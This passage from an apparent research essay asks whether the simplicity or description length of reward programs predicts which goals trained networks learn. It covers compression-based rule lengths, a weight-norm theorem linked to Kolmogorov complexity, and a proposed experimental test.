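The full model also lets training on one feature affect the value of another, and it uses the same 57 fitted numbers for all 298 networks. It predicted the networks' choices better than the alternatives Brown and Young tried, even when fitted to networks trained on one task and tested on networks trained on two. A version that ignored task order did almost as well, so order accounts for only a small part of the differences between networks. The study used one architecture, one training algorithm and one random seed for each network.

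One could build a grammar from these saliences by giving more salient features shorter code words. The code lengths would then come from measurements of networks rather than from a programmer's view of what is simple.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, do something similar for image classification. Their networks had to decide whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. The digit's shape determined the label apart from some added noise, but its colour gave a hint, and so did a pattern of pixels along one edge. To measure the length of a rule based on one feature, they scrambled the others, trained new networks on more and more examples, and added up the extra surprise along the way:

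L(rule) ≈ Σ [log₂ p_N(yᵢ | xᵢ) − log₂ pᵢ(yᵢ | xᵢ)].

Here a network trained on the earlier examples assigns probability pᵢ(yᵢ | xᵢ) to the correct label of example i, and p_N is the fully trained network. A rule is short by this measure if networks learn it from few examples.

The theory predicts that a network will use the rule with the lowest sum of length and surprise. A longer rule, like an added clause in a reward program, should take over once it has saved more bits than it adds. For example, a rule that is 3,000 bits longer and saves 0.3 bits per example should take over after 10,000 examples. Marty and colleagues varied the features and found a correlation of 0.976 between the predicted switching points and those of real networks. In one set-up, more data led networks to switch from colour to the digit's shape, which was an improvement. In another, it led them to switch from the shape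 to edge patterns, which predicted the training labels better but could fail in new conditions.

This is good evidence that description length can predict what networks learn, provided one measures it by training networks. It doesn't show that counting symbols in a grammar would work. Marty and colleagues note that the length depends on the learner, which may already have relevant knowledge, and suggest that pretraining makes some rules shorter to describe. Their networks also classified images rather than pursuing goals.

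### Do small weights mean short programs?

A recent theorem links training to program length more generally. Training often includes weight decay, which pulls a network's weights towards zero. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) considers networks that apply the same layers repeatedly and store their weights at a fixed precision. Let K be the Kolmogorov complexity of a function. As K grows, the smallest total weight that a network needs to compute the function approaches K / log₂ K, in suitable units. For very complex functions, the network with the smallest weights is therefore close to the shortest program.

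The theorem is too coarse to compare individual goals. By its formula, a function with K = 10,000 would need about 753 units of weight. Another 5 bits would add only a third of a unit, while a 1 per cent error in the approximation would be more than 7 units. The theorem also concerns the best possible network, and Musat does not analyse whether training finds it. K measures the entire function from inputs to actions, and, as with Armstrong and Mindermann's planners and rewards, a short description of the whole doesn't determine which part of it is the goal.

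The simplicity that networks favour may also be quite different from the simplicity of programs. *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (2025) questions whether the two match, and notes that networks tend to give nearby inputs the same label. A one-line program can check whether an odd number of switches are on, but flipping any one switch changes the answer, so the most similar inputs need different labels. Assuming that nearby inputs share a label is therefore different from preferring short programs. Sterkenburg points out that every learning algorithm relies on restrictive assumptions, which help it in some circumstances and make it fail in others.

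### How to test the bridge

To test whether training favors goals with shorter reward programs, researchers would have to choose the grammar for those programs before training any networks. They could then design 50 tasks, each with two goals that coincide in training and differ in length by up to 10 bits. For each task, they would train 100 networks from different random starting weights, test them in situations where the two goals call for different behavior, and count how many networks pursue each goal. If each extra bit halved the odds that a network pursued the longer goal, a 5-bit difference would lead about 97 networks in 100 to pursue the shorter one. If it took two extra bits to halve the odds, about 85 would. Either result would support using program length to predict a network's goal, as long as the effect of each bit was the same across tasks and architectures.

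The researchers could also adapt the method of Marty and colleagues to goals, by training new networks on tasks in which only one of the two goals earns reward and recording how quickly they learn it. If learning speed predicted the counts, and adding the goals' lengths in the grammar did not improve the prediction, the grammar would not be a useful guide to learned goals. The grammar would also fail as a guide if networks learned the shorter goal more often in one architecture but less often in another, or if an earlier training task reversed the result, because the goals' lengths in the grammar would be the same each time.

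Even a grammar that passed the test would only have predicted behaviour. In CoinRun, one network's actor and critic fitted different goals. To connect a reward program with a learned goal, researchers would have to find the part of the network that seems to represent the goal, alter it, and check whether behaviour changes as the program predicts.
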